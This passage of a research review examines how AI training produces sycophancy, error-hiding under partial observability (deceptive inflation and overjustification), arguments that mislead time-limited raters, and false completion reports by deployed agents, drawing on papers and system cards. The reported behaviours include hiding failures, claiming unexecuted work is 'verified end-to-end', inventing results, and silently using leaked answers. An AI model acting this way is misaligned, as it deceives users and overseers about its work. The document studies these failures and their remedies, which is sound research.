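| Agreeing with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Excessive validation and tact in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

A model that ignored the user's view would score about 50% on opinion agreement. Most of the rise in both opinion agreement and social sycophancy came before preference training. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points. The largest late-stage increase was in OLMo 3, whose agreement with users' opinions rose by 11.7 points during training on verifiable rewards, after preference training.

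Yang and colleagues also looked for sycophancy in the training data. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. In all three families, the four highest-scoring datasets were used for fine-tuning, and many of these contained personas and cheerful language. Fine-tuning also used 7 to 43 times as many examples as preference training. But preferred answers activated the pattern more than rejected ones in every family, so the preference data also pushed toward sycophancy.

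These findings don't rule out human feedback as a cause. Much of the fine-tuning data came from larger commercial models that had already had preference training, as Yang and colleagues acknowledge, and a small model can pick up the effects of human feedback by imitating such models. The preference data for OLMo 3 and Tülu 3 also relied heavily on AI models to write the answers and choose between them, so these checkpoints mostly test preference optimisation and provide little direct evidence about human raters.

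Yao and colleagues found that all their base models gave more weight to a claim from a professor than to one from an unreliable stranger, and that later training mostly preserved this ranking of sources. But the three base models they could test in conversation usually kept their answers when a user objected without giving a reason. The post-trained models gave way more often, abandoning 6 to 52% of even their most firmly held answers. Tülu 3 gave way most often after fine-tuning and less often after preference training, while OLMo 2 gave way more often after each stage of post-training.

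Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*, likewise found that base models generally gave way much less than their post-trained versions. This appears to conflict with the table's first row, where base models abandoned correct answers most often, but the tests differed. Yang and colleagues used open-ended questions and rebuttals that escalated to include justifications and citations, while Yao and colleagues objected without giving a reason to change the answer.

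### Learning to give way from neutral data

Preference training can increase sycophancy even if the preferred answers are not sycophantic. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, tested OLMo 3 on 1,000 factual questions and challenged its answers with 11 objections, such as "Are you sure?" The model abandoned correct answers 12% of the time before preference training and 32% afterwards. Yang and colleagues had found a rise of only 3.3 points at the same stage, but on a test where the model gave in about 60% of the time even before preference training.

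The data contained almost no examples that could have taught this behavior directly. Only 11 of roughly 260,000 examples involved a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model wrongly accepting the correction. An AI judge found agreement with the user's stance in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When exactly one of two answers endorsed a false premise, that answer was preferred only 10.6% of the time.

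The problem came from the pair of models that wrote the answers. For about half the data, a large Qwen model had written every preferred answer and a small one every rejected answer. The large model was 22.5 times as likely as the small one to abandon a correct answer under pressure. Training OLMo 3 to favour the large model's answers seems to have passed on this tendency, although the answers looked harmless. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels to favour the small model's answers, OLMo 3 gave way only 0.6% of the time.

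They repeated the experiment with 15 pairs of models. The log ratio of the two models' rates of giving way explained 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. Removing the 60,000 examples that seemed most responsible made little difference. Fine-tuning on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase, so the contrast between the two models mattered more than the content of the preferred answers.

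This limits the explanation by Shapira and colleagues, in which raters' bias towards agreement enters the reward and optimisation amplifies it. The covariance formula still holds because it takes the reward as given, but here the implied reward favoured yielding to the user even though the comparisons had no matching bias. A developer could remove every flattering answer from the preferred side of a dataset and still train a model that abandons correct answers.

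Sycophancy can therefore arise without human feedback. Human feedback probably still contributes, since people prefer flattering answers in some settings and OpenAI linked such a preference to a real failure. No study comparing training checkpoints has yet measured how much it contributes to sycophancy in a commercial assistant.

### Instructions, personality and commercial pressure

Instructions can also make a model flatter people without further training. In Cheng and colleagues' live experiment, the flattering and critical models were the same version of GPT-4o with different system prompts. The flattering one, which was told to take the user's side, endorsed users about as often as ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-5 did when given the same conversations. In April 2025, OpenAI used a new system prompt as an emergency fix to reduce sycophancy before it replaced the model.

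An assistant can be friendly without endorsing what users do. Cheng and colleagues worded the same verdicts in either a warm or a neutral tone, and the tone did not significantly change how strongly people believed they were in the right. Making an assistant colder without changing its judgements would therefore probably not help, but a developer could change the judgements and keep the warmth.

Commercial pressure affects which reward signals a company uses, which personality it aims for and when it considers a model ready. Cheng and colleagues argue that developers have little reason to reduce sycophancy, since people return to models that affirm them. OpenAI launched the April update on the strength of users' reactions, which fits this argument. But it withdrew the update within days, which shows that flattery can also hurt a company, at least when it is obvious. The November 2024 version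 of GPT-4o had endorsed users in 91% of the advice cases where it took a side, yet it stayed in use. Market pressure may therefore remove only the flattery that people notice, leaving the kind they mistake for good advice.

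## What happens when raters see only part of what the assistant did?

A rater who compares two chat answers can read both in full. But when an assistant installs software or browses the web, much of its work is out of sight, and the rater has to guess what happened from a log or a summary. Lang and colleagues drop the assumption that raters see everything and keep the other assumptions behind the guarantee for unlimited comparisons. They prove that training can then reward an assistant for hiding problems, or for wasting effort on showing that things went well.

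### Rewarding what the rater believes

In the model, the assistant sees the full state of its environment at every step. The rater sees only an observation of each state, and several states may produce the same one. The rater forms a belief from the sequence of observations, assigning a probability to each trajectory that might have occurred. The apparent reward is the average true reward of those trajectories, weighted by the rater's probabilities. For example, if the rater thinks a log is equally likely to reflect work worth 1 or −5, its apparent reward is −2.

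Raters' choices between logs follow the Bradley–Terry formula, with apparent reward in place of true reward. A standard reward model does not correct for this. Given unlimited comparisons, it learns the apparent reward of every trajectory up to a constant, and training then favours the policy whose work looks best to the rater.

### Hidden errors and needless logs

Lang and colleagues give the example of an assistant that installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and may then try to install CUDA, software for computing on graphics cards. A successful CUDA installation adds 10 points and a failed one subtracts 5. The assistant can also suppress error messages. If it does, a failure subtracts 6, because the rater would rather know about it.

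The rater sees only the log. If it shows that the driver was installed but has no entry for CUDA, either the assistant didn't try to install CUDA or it failed and hid the error. Let s be the rater's suspicion, the probability they assign to a hidden failure. This log then has an apparent reward of 1 − 6s.

Suppose CUDA installs successfully half the time. An assistant that logs errors openly has an average reward of 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (−4) = 3.5, and its apparent reward to the rater is the same. An assistant that hides errors has a true average reward of 3.0, but its apparent reward is 0.5 × 11 + 0.5 × (1 − 6s), or 6 − 3s.

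| Policy | True reward | Apparent reward at 50% suspicion | Apparent reward at 90% suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3.0 | 4.5 | 3.3 |
| Don't try CUDA | 1.0 | −2.0 | −4.4 |

RLHF therefore teaches the assistant to hide errors when the rater's suspicion is below 5/6 and to log them when it is above. When Lang and colleagues trained reward models on a simulated rater's choices, the behaviour switched where the formula predicted. This confirms the algebra but isn't evidence about real raters.

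If CUDA installs successfully only one time in ten, the best policy is not to try, but no level of suspicion among raters leads to that policy. Hiding errors always looks better to raters than not trying, because it leaves the same silent log except when CUDA installs and the log shows a success. At 90% suspicion, open logging looks best, at −2.5, so the assistant attempts an installation that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything.

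In another example, the assistant installs Python, which earns a reward of 1, and may then try to install NumPy, a library for numerical work. Success adds 5, failure subtracts 1, and each is equally likely. The default log records failures but not successes. A verbose option records successes too, but the rater dislikes the long log, which subtracts 1. Installing NumPy with the default log is the best policy, with an expected true reward of 3, compared with 2.5 for the verbose option and 1 for not trying NumPy.

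A sceptical rater might think there is only a 10% chance that NumPy is installed when the log is silent. Quiet installation then looks worth 0.75 and verbose installation 2.5, so the assistant learns to produce needlessly long logs. If the rater puts the chance above 30%, the assistant learns to skip NumPy and let the rater assume it is there. Quiet installation never looks best, because it sometimes fails visibly and skipping NumPy always leaves a silent log.

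### Why one of two failures must occur

Lang and colleagues define two kinds of error for each trajectory:

overestimation error = apparent reward − true reward, or 0 if that is negative

underestimation error = true reward − apparent reward, or 0 if that is negative

They then average each error over the trajectories a policy produces. A policy shows deceptive inflation if it has higher overestimation error and higher apparent reward than a reference policy, as when it hides CUDA errors. It shows overjustification if it has lower underestimation error and lower true reward than the reference policy, as with the verbose NumPy logs.

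In Filan's podcast interview *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, Emmons, a co-author of the paper, illustrates deceptive inflation and overjustification with a child whose parents have told him to clean the house. Sweeping dirt under the furniture is deceptive inflation. Carrying the broom through the living room so that his parents will see it is overjustification, because it slows the cleaning and interrupts their television. Neither definition requires intent, so an assistant that finds by trial and error that suppressing messages earns better ratings meets the definition of deceptive inflation even if it has no notion of what raters believe.

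The main theorem assumes deterministic observations, meaning that a given state always looks the same to the rater. Under that assumption, if RLHF selects a policy that is not truly optimal, that policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, compared with any truly optimal policy that RLHF would not select.

The proof starts from an identity that holds for every policy:

overestimation error − underestimation error = apparent reward − true reward

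Switching from the truly optimal policy to the one RLHF selects raises apparent reward and lowers true reward, so apparent reward minus true reward increases. That difference equals overestimation minus underestimation, so overestimation must rise or underestimation must fall. More overestimation counts as deceptive inflation because apparent reward has risen, and less underestimation counts as overjustification because true reward has fallen.

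The theorem applies only if RLHF rejects the optimal policy, because its conclusion can fail when two policies tie. At a suspicion of exactly 5/6, hiding CUDA errors and logging them both look worth 3.5 to the rater. Hiding still makes the rater overestimate the result by 0.5, but it gains no apparent reward over logging, so it meets neither definition.

The identity applies whenever one policy looks better than another but is worse, even if the developer didn't use reinforcement learning. Lang and colleagues extend their analysis to direct preference optimisation, and Emmons expects the same trade-off in any process that maximises people's estimate of the results.

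The theorem doesn't limit how small or large the loss is. In the CUDA example, the loss from hiding errors is 0.5 when installation succeeds half the time, while the loss from needless open attempts is 3.5 when installation succeeds one time in ten. Overjustification at least leaves the rater better informed, and Emmons accepts its description as a "tax" on caution.

### Can training allow for what the rater believes?

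If a faulty screen swaps red and blue, a developer who knows this can correct the rater's stated preferences. Lang and colleagues ask how far this kind of correction can go if the developer knows exactly what the rater would believe after seeing any log.

Unlimited comparisons still reveal only the apparent reward of each log, up to a constant. Any two reward functions that give every log the same apparent reward lead to the same choices. The ambiguity theorem describes what remains unknown:

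ambiguity = ker B ∩ im Γ

Here B averages true rewards into apparent ones, and ker B contains every change to the trajectories' rewards that this averaging cancels out. Γ adds up the rewards of the states along each trajectory, and im Γ contains every set of totals this can produce. The comparisons determine the rewards of all trajectories, up to a constant, exactly when zero is the only change in both ker B and im Γ.

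The CUDA example fails this test. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed errors, and is worth 10 in both cases. Suppose the rater considers both cases equally likely. If success were worth 0 without suppression and 20 with it, the average reward for that log would still be 10, and the rater would make all the same choices. No amount of feedback can therefore rule out this second reward function, under which the best policy is to suppress errors.

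The NumPy example passes. Visible outcomes reveal that doing nothing is worth 0, failing to install NumPy without Python is worth −1, and failing after installing Python is worth 0. Python alone must therefore be worth 1. If a silent log has an apparent reward of 1.5 and the rater gives a 10% chance to quiet success, then

0.1 × value of quiet success + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5

so quiet success is worth 6, which is correct.

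Lang and colleagues compared standard RLHF with a version that took the rater's beliefs into account:

| Setting | Standard RLHF | With beliefs modelled |
|---|---|---|
| CUDA, 50% success, 50% suspicion | Hides errors | Hides errors |
| CUDA, 10% success, 90% suspicion | Tries, logs errors | Doesn't try (optimal) |
| NumPy, 90% trust | Doesn't try | Installs quietly (optimal) |
| NumPy, 10% trust | Installs verbosely | Installs quietly (optimal) |

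Modelling the rater's beliefs gave the optimal policy in three of the four settings, but Lang and colleagues attribute one of these successes, in the CUDA setting, to luck, because the comparisons there still left the reward ambiguous. Training used the exact beliefs and choice probabilities of a simulated rater, so the test shows only that the idea can work.

Modelling the rater's beliefs can make matters worse. Suppose actions A and B look identical and are each worth 0, while C looks different and is worth 1. Standard RLHF correctly chooses C. If the rater thinks A and B are equally likely, a learner that models this belief could assign 2 to A and −2 to B, since these also average 0, and choose A. The learner would also need a safe way to choose among the rewards that fit the feedback.

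### Do the assumptions hold?

Developers don't know raters' beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues prove that if there is no ambiguity, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a proportionate error in the inferred reward. But the constant of proportionality can be large. In the NumPy example, if the rater's trust is 10% and the developer assumes 20%, the inferred value of quiet success falls from 6 to 3.5. Verbose installation then has the higher inferred value again, so the assistant goes back to producing long logs.

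Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, also think it unrealistic that people assign probabilities to entire sequences of states. They instead assume that a rater judges how strongly certain features are present, such as whether a robot hand has grasped a ball. In an early experiment they cite, raters watching a video sometimes rewarded a hand that was only in front of the ball. A developer who knew what the raters believed could treat their approval as a reward for grasping rather than for the hand's actual position. The approach also covers raters who see everything but can't judge it, such as someone who reads an entire proof but can't tell whether it is correct.

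Lang and Forré prove that the developer could use a broader model in place of the rater's exact list of features, if that model can represent every reward and pattern of feedback that the exact list allows and leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building one from the internal representations of a large AI model, but they haven't tested this.

Replacing the Bradley–Terry model of how raters choose wouldn't remove the problem. Suppose an assistant can make a thorough repair worth 1 or a superficial one worth 0. The two look the same, except that the thorough repair visibly fails 1% of the time, which is also worth 0. If raters prefer what looks like a successful repair, they favor the superficial one because it never visibly fails. If they prefer visible failure, the assistant learns to fail. Lang and colleagues use a case like this to show that no way of choosing between the two appearances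 favors the best action.

A rater who knew the assistant's exact policy and reasoned perfectly would estimate its average reward correctly, even without seeing anything it did. But training keeps changing the policy. If an assistant always hides CUDA errors, a silent log always means failure, so the rater's suspicion of silent logs should be 100%. Training would then favour open logging, and silent logs would disappear. If the rater's suspicion gradually fell below 5/6, training would favour hiding errors again.

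Training may also stop well before the optimum the theorem describes. At 50% suspicion, hiding CUDA errors looks one point better than logging them. If the base policy always tries CUDA and hides errors 1% of the time, the KL-penalised optimum hides them 2.7% of the time at β = 1 and 60% at β = 0.2.

Finally, Lang and colleagues assume a fixed observation process, in which the assistant affects what the rater sees only by changing the state of the environment. They do not consider systems that report on their own results, such as one that manages someone's savings and tells them the balance is growing. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, let the assistant's actions change observations directly, but assume that it shares the person's goals. They prove that even this assistant must sometimes take an action that gives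 the person less information than an otherwise equivalent one.

An assistant may withhold information to communicate something more important, or to learn a person's preferences from how they respond. It doesn't need to test preferences this way if the person can simply state them. An assistant may also simplify what a person sees if full information would lead to more mistakes. Withholding information is therefore not proof of a bad reward, and a blanket penalty for it could sometimes make an assistant less useful.

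### Giving the rater better information

The most direct remedy is to show raters more, which narrows the gap between apparent and true reward. In the CUDA example, recording every command would be enough. The rater could then tell whether the assistant had hidden a failure or never made an attempt. The apparent reward for hiding errors would equal its true reward of 3.0, and RLHF would select open logging.

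Real logs can run to thousands of lines, so developers may only be able to check some runs fully. Suppose the CUDA assistant's reward is the average of the scores from checked and unchecked runs. At 50% suspicion, raters would have to check more than two-thirds of runs before open logging earned a higher reward. If they checked only 10%, each hidden failure they caught would need an extra penalty of more than 17 points. Random checks can therefore work at a low rate, but only if the penalty far exceeds the harm done.

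Tools can make full records easier to use. *Transect* (2026) describes software that turns long transcripts into reports that link to the source material, so reviewers can check the original events. It also warns that AI systems that scan transcripts can overstate their confidence and human reviewers may read too much into the results.

An AI judge can inspect more than a person has time for. *Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge that Reads the World* (2026) gives a judge tools to examine recorded screens and files, and instructs it to rely on what happened instead of the agent's account. But this judge can't see the code the agent ran. *AgentHorizon* (2026) found that AI judges of long computer tasks were worst at detecting harmful side effects, so a judge may confirm that the requested file exists but miss a damaging step. If such a judge supplies the reward, it takes the rater's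 place in the theorem, and training favours work that looks good to the judge.

When raters wait for results, their beliefs depend less on what the assistant says. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained shopping assistants on feedback from an AI evaluator that had seen a simulated outcome, such as whether a television had the resolution the customer needed. The simulator can predict outcomes without reading the assistant's conversation with the customer. Its predictions may still be wrong, but the assistant can't improve them by exaggerating if the simulator doesn't read the conversation.

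They tested the trained models on 200 people:

| Measure | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on feedback after outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Buyers' regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Ratings given before the outcome was known barely distinguished the two models, although one left customers worse off on average than if they had bought nothing. This is good evidence for delaying feedback when a purchase soon proves right or wrong. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not be enough for longer chains of cause and effect. This method would also miss a hidden error that surfaces a year later, unless the simulator predicted it.

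*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (2026) reports results from three agent tasks in which raters rarely saw the full history. Ordinary training for task success raised deception to nearly 100%, while a method that modified the evaluation brought it close to zero. That method also outperformed the strongest alternative in the two tasks that measured success without forbidden tools.

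## Do assistants mislead the people who rate and use them?

Raters can misjudge work they can see in full if they don't have time to check it. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes such mistakes more common. Earlier experiments had produced misleading models on purpose, by asking for deception or rewarding it. This study tested whether ordinary training would produce them unintentionally.

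### Raters with three or ten minutes

In one reading comprehension task, the model received a question about a long story and two possible answers, chose one and argued for it. People without a time limit had already established the correct answer. Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to decide which answer was right, using the story and the model's argument. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people about 15 minutes to read, so the readers could check only parts of them.

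The other task was programming. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program solved a problem, and they could run it and write their own tests. A program counted as correct if it passed all the benchmark's tests, which averaged 34 per problem. In both tasks, raters earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers used proximal policy optimisation to train models with about 7 billion parameters. For reading, they tried two reward models, one fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments and the other to public votes from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human verdicts on programs to fit a reward model, so they used a rule to imitate the raters. People in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with two or three simple tests, so the rule gave a reward of 1 to any program that passed the benchmark's two simplest tests. The rule's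 correlation with the raters' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation between raters (0.63) and higher than that of true correctness (0.49).

RLHF barely changed how often the models were right, but people approved of their answers more often:

| | Reading, Chatbot Arena reward | Reading, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 9.4 | 6.0 | 14.3 |
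| Wrong judgements, before → after | 40.8% → 48.2% | 42.9% → 58.5% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted, before → after | 46.7% → 70.2% | 41.0% → 65.1% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The last row covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in which questions were hard doesn't affect it. In the middle column, raters ended up doing worse than chance.

Raters put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's work. They used their full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions, and on the programming task they spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests. The effect was also widespread, with between 71% and 90% of raters, depending on the setting, making more mistakes after the model was trained. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate and its remaining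 errors misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the problem.

Both versions of the reading model invented evidence, but the trained version's inventions were more relevant and its arguments more consistent. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to follow, and its faulty programs often passed every test a rater thought of. In one case, its program passed 26.8% of the benchmark's tests and the original model's program passed 58.3%, but only the original model's program failed the rater's own tests.

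None of this shows that the models internally represented their wrong answers as wrong. A detector based on internal activity had worked almost perfectly on a model trained to insert flaws on command, but it did little better than chance on these models. One possible reason is that a model rewarded for passing two simple tests can earn that reward without representing its program as faulty.

### The missing stories

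Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll set out to build on this experiment and found problems in its code. They describe the problems in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts, 2026).

The code cut each story to a few hundred tokens before giving it to the model in training. Chandna and colleagues had GPT-4o check the shortened stories, and it judged that 86 to 88% of them didn't contain enough information to answer the questions. The reward models were given the question, the two answers and the argument, but not the story. The trained model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward model couldn't check it. When Chandna and colleagues reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

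They then fixed the setup for the Chatbot Arena reward. They replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and had the model reason before it answered. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had fallen from about 52% to about 50%. The proxy reward rose in both experiments.

This is strong evidence against treating the original reading result as typical of RLHF, but weaker evidence about which change mattered. When Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and prompts but removed the stories, accuracy stayed near chance. They still found no reward hacking, which they define as accuracy falling as the proxy reward rises. So restoring the stories explains most of the gain in accuracy, but the newer model or the reasoning step was enough to remove the decline.

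Chandna and colleagues also use a narrower definition than Wen and colleagues, who argued that approval rose much more than accuracy did, which can happen while accuracy stays flat. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so nobody knows whether people would have found the retrained model's errors more convincing.

A model can become more accurate while its wrong answers become more misleading. Suppose accuracy rises from 49% to 72%, and the share of wrong answers that people accept rises from 47% to 70%, as that share did in the original study. Wrong answers that people accept would then fall from 24% to 20% of all answers, so people would be misled less often overall, even though they would catch a smaller share of the errors.

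The repair covered one of the three settings. Each run took eight high-end processors about three days, and the team lacked the resources to test every change separately. They did not retrain with the task-specific reward, although that reward model also lacked the story. For programming, they only inspected the data. The code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have favoured dense code that is hard to read. These faults are milder than the missing stories, so the programming result is more reliable, though it comes from only ten raters and has a p-value of 0.049.

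The original researchers replied that they had withheld the story from the reward model on purpose, because real raters cannot check a long document in a few minutes and judges in earlier research on AI debate had also worked without the full text. They added that common training software shortens inputs, and that companies with less computing power than the leading laboratories may still have to accept this. They still describe the deception as unintended, but agree that others could define "unintended" differently.

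The reply is a reasonable defense of withholding the story from the judge, but it doesn't explain why the model being trained shouldn't see the story either, since a rater's lack of time doesn't keep the model from reading it. Chandna and colleagues point out that the judges in the debate research also had other help in checking arguments. The paper mentioned neither choice. It was presented as a study of standard practice, and readers took it as one.

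### What the dispute means for the theory

The faults in the code created the conditions assumed by Lang and colleagues' theorem, in which raters see only part of what happened. If a right answer and a wrong one come with equally good arguments, a judge that can't see the story has to score them equally. Training on those scores therefore can't favour the right answer, though it can still favour better arguments. If the model can't see the story either, better arguments are almost the only improvement it can make.

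The result also fits the definition of deceptive inflation, because after training the answers looked better and people overestimated them more than before. Giving the story back to the judge brought apparent and true reward closer together and raised accuracy. Both experiments are therefore consistent with the theory, but their results differ on how often ordinary training meets its assumptions.

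A careful developer wouldn't deliberately train a model on questions that it can't answer and the judge can't check. But someone who reads an agent's summary of a day's programming without opening the log is in much the same position as the judge who didn't have the story. The agent does have the log, so it could report accurately.

### False reports by agents in use

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model with different safeguards. For their June 2026 system card, Anthropic had an AI reviewer check 886 everyday internal uses of a nearly final version of the model for clear mistakes that a competent employee would not make. In 41 cases (4.6%), the model stated an unchecked guess as fact. In 16 (1.8%), it reported work as done or verified when it wasn't, and in three (0.3%), it invented details.

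These categories mix different kinds of failure. In one case, the model was monitoring a software release and reported no sign of errors. It had searched for only one type of error, while 77,000 of another type accumulated. That report was careless, but the search had in fact found nothing. In another case, a user asked the model to rebuild a revenue report, and it described the result as "verified end-to-end". It had run only static checks and never executed the report, which failed as soon as the user tried it. In a third, it wrote up a security flaw based on a test session in which nothing had happened.

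The first mistake is about the state of the world, and a person could make it honestly. The other two are about the model's own actions, which were recorded in its session. They are misreports whether or not the model had anything like an intention to deceive. Anthropic sees no clear line between missing a problem and ignoring one, so it treats failures of diligence as possible failures of alignment. The reason for doing so becomes stronger as models get better at spotting errors.

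Misleading reports have become less common in training. For its September 2026 system card on Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic used a classifier to find training episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. In the same set of environments, the classifier flagged 0.59% of episodes for Claude Opus 4.6, the oldest model compared, and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Other recent models ranged from 0.16% to 0.30%. In a separate audit with simulated users, Mythos 5.1 was also less likely than earlier models to falsely claim it had finished a task.

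The classifier flags only clear-cut contradictions, so the true rates are probably higher. The 1.8% from everyday use and the 0.18% from training come from different models, tasks and definitions, so the difference doesn't show that models behave worse outside training.

Harder tests give higher rates and a less consistent trend. For the June card, Anthropic asked models to summarise the work in recorded coding sessions with obvious failures, such as failed tests or missing features. It chose sessions in which the original model had misled the user. According to Digital Applied (2026), a company blog that reviewed the card, 4.6% of the new model's summaries were dishonest, compared with 65.2% for the older Claude Sonnet 4.6. The new model did slightly worse than Claude Opus 4.8, its immediate predecessor in the comparison.

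Mythos 5 also did worse when something it needed was missing. When Anthropic asked models to run code or read files without giving them a tool to do so, Mythos 5 avoided inventing a result 87% of the time, compared with 95% for Opus 4.8. When a prompt referred to an attachment or an earlier conversation that didn't exist, Mythos 5 avoided making up the missing content 82% of the time, compared with 91 to 94% for the three other recent models. Yet Mythos 5 had answered more factual questions correctly than its predecessors. Anthropic's explanation is that it is more inclined to attempt an answer than to decline, which helps when it has the information it needs but leads to invention when it doesn't.

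### Leaving things out

A summary can be misleading even if every statement in it is true. In coding tasks where the solution had been left in the files, Mythos 5.1 used it without telling the user 70.1% of the time, according to Anthropic's September card. Opus 5's rate was higher. Using such a solution isn't always wrong, but a user who thinks the model worked out the answer itself will overestimate what the model can do.

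An assistant's wording can also mislead users. In one test for the June card, a script counted people of unknown age as zero years old. Opus 4.8 corrected the calculation and told the user. Mythos 5 noticed the same fault but kept it and called it a "convention", while mentioning that it lowered the averages. The user had the facts in both cases, but would be less likely to recognize the fault as a mistake from Mythos 5's report.

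Asking a model directly takes little effort and usually gets an honest answer. In another test, Anthropic gave models problems whose answers they might come across in places they were not supposed to use. In the vast majority of cases, models that had seen such an answer admitted it when asked afterwards. They volunteered the information less often. Mythos 5 failed to report leaks in about 25% of episodes even when instructed to do so. Every model became less likely to mention a leaked answer when the instructions described using one as cheating, so a warning meant to encourage honesty can make a report less complete.

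### Error or deception?

Anthropic has some evidence that a model can make a false report while internally representing it as false. In a session where it could not run code, an early version of Mythos 5.1 rewrote the computer opponent for a browser game and wrote that one version "wins decisively" in its runs. Anthropic used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. At that point in the text, the tool's output described the model as inventing the results and never having run the game.

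This is one example from sessions that monitoring had already flagged, and the translating tool is itself a trained model that can be wrong. The example doesn't show how common this kind of false report is, but it makes it hard to attribute all false reports to confusion about what happened.

Reading the reasoning a model writes before it answers is an easier way to tell error from deception, but this reasoning is becoming less reliable for oversight. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports this decline in the company's own model, and the UK AI Security Institute found it in frontier models in December 2026. Checking an agent's report against the record of its actions doesn't depend on that reasoning.

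A model's behaviour can improve even as monitoring becomes less effective. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that a model with no observed failures may still be unreliable in other settings, and that models may recognise when they are being tested. The flags also cover misbehaviour in general, so they provide little evidence about false reports.

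A model can also become more honest in one way and less honest in another, which a single honesty score would hide. Mythos 5.1 made fewer false claims about finished work than earlier Claude models, but when a system prompt called for it, it was more willing to assert something it had elsewhere identified as false, such as that the moon landing was faked.

Nearly all these rates come from developers testing their own models, and at Anthropic other Claude models did much of the grading. When Anthropic checked for favouritism, Mythos 5.1 graded transcripts about 0.1 points out of 10 more leniently if told that Claude had written them. This bias is too small to explain the large differences between models, but the check doesn't rule out errors that all Claude graders share.

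### How much does RLHF explain?

RLHF probably contributes to misleading reports, but the evidence better supports a broader explanation, that training can reward a model for misleading any judge that can't check its claims. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, an automatic rule determined the rewards, without a reward model or human raters. Training still produced programs that fooled people, because the rule missed the same errors they did.

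Some fabrication may arise without being rewarded. In ordinary text, a request to run a program is often followed by its output, so a model that has only learned to continue text would tend to invent output. Later training has to replace the invented output with a statement that the model can't run programs. The invented tool results in Anthropic's tests could be a remnant of that tendency.

Rewarding correct answers can also encourage guessing. If a right answer scores 1 and both a wrong answer and an admission of ignorance score 0, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right raises the expected reward. If a wrong answer scores −1, guessing raises it only when the chance is above 50%. This holds whether the reward comes from human raters or an answer key, and it matches Mythos 5's pattern of giving more correct answers while also inventing missing material more often.

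Whether training encourages false reports on coding work depends heavily on what the reward covers. A unit test checks only the program, so it neither encourages nor discourages a false summary. If a person or an AI judge also scores the summary without checking the log, a convincing claim of success scores higher than an admission of failure. Anthropic's published rates don't separate these cases. Newer models misreport less in the same environments (0.18%, down from 0.59%), but Anthropic changed much else between those models, so the drop doesn't reveal the cause.

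Researchers could settle more of this with a controlled experiment that trains three copies of one agent on the same tasks. The reward would ignore the first copy's summaries, score the second's without the log, and score the third's against the log. Researchers would then compare how often each copy made false reports. Scoring summaries against the log is also the obvious remedy, since classifiers like Anthropic's can already compare a report with a session, but training would still favour any false reports the classifiers missed.

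## Whose preferences does a single reward represent?

Raters who have checked everything may still disagree because they want different things, but a reward model gives each answer a single score. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that these scores rank answers by a voting rule called the Borda count.

### How fitting adds up votes

Suppose someone asks an assistant a political question. Answer A takes a side, B sets out both sides, and C declines to answer. Of 100 raters, 55 rank A over B over C, and 45 rank B over C over A. The Borda count gives an answer one point each time a rater places it above another answer:

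| Answer | Points from the 55 | Points from the 45 | Total | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (takes a side) | 110 | 0 | 110 | 0 |
| B (sets out both sides) | 55 | 90 | 145 | 0.53 |
| C (declines) | 0 | 45 | 45 | −0.99 |

A majority prefers A to B, but B has the highest Borda count and the highest reward. The last column lists the rewards from a Bradley–Terry fit to these votes, with A's reward set to zero.

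*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives a short proof that the fitted rewards rank answers in the same order as their Borda counts. At the best fit, each answer's predicted win rates must add up to the same total as its actual ones. B beats A 45% of the time and C 100% of the time, a total of 145. The fitted rewards predict 63% and 82%, which also total 145, even though both predictions are wrong and the first reverses the preference between A and B. A higher reward always means a higher predicted total, and so a higher Borda count.

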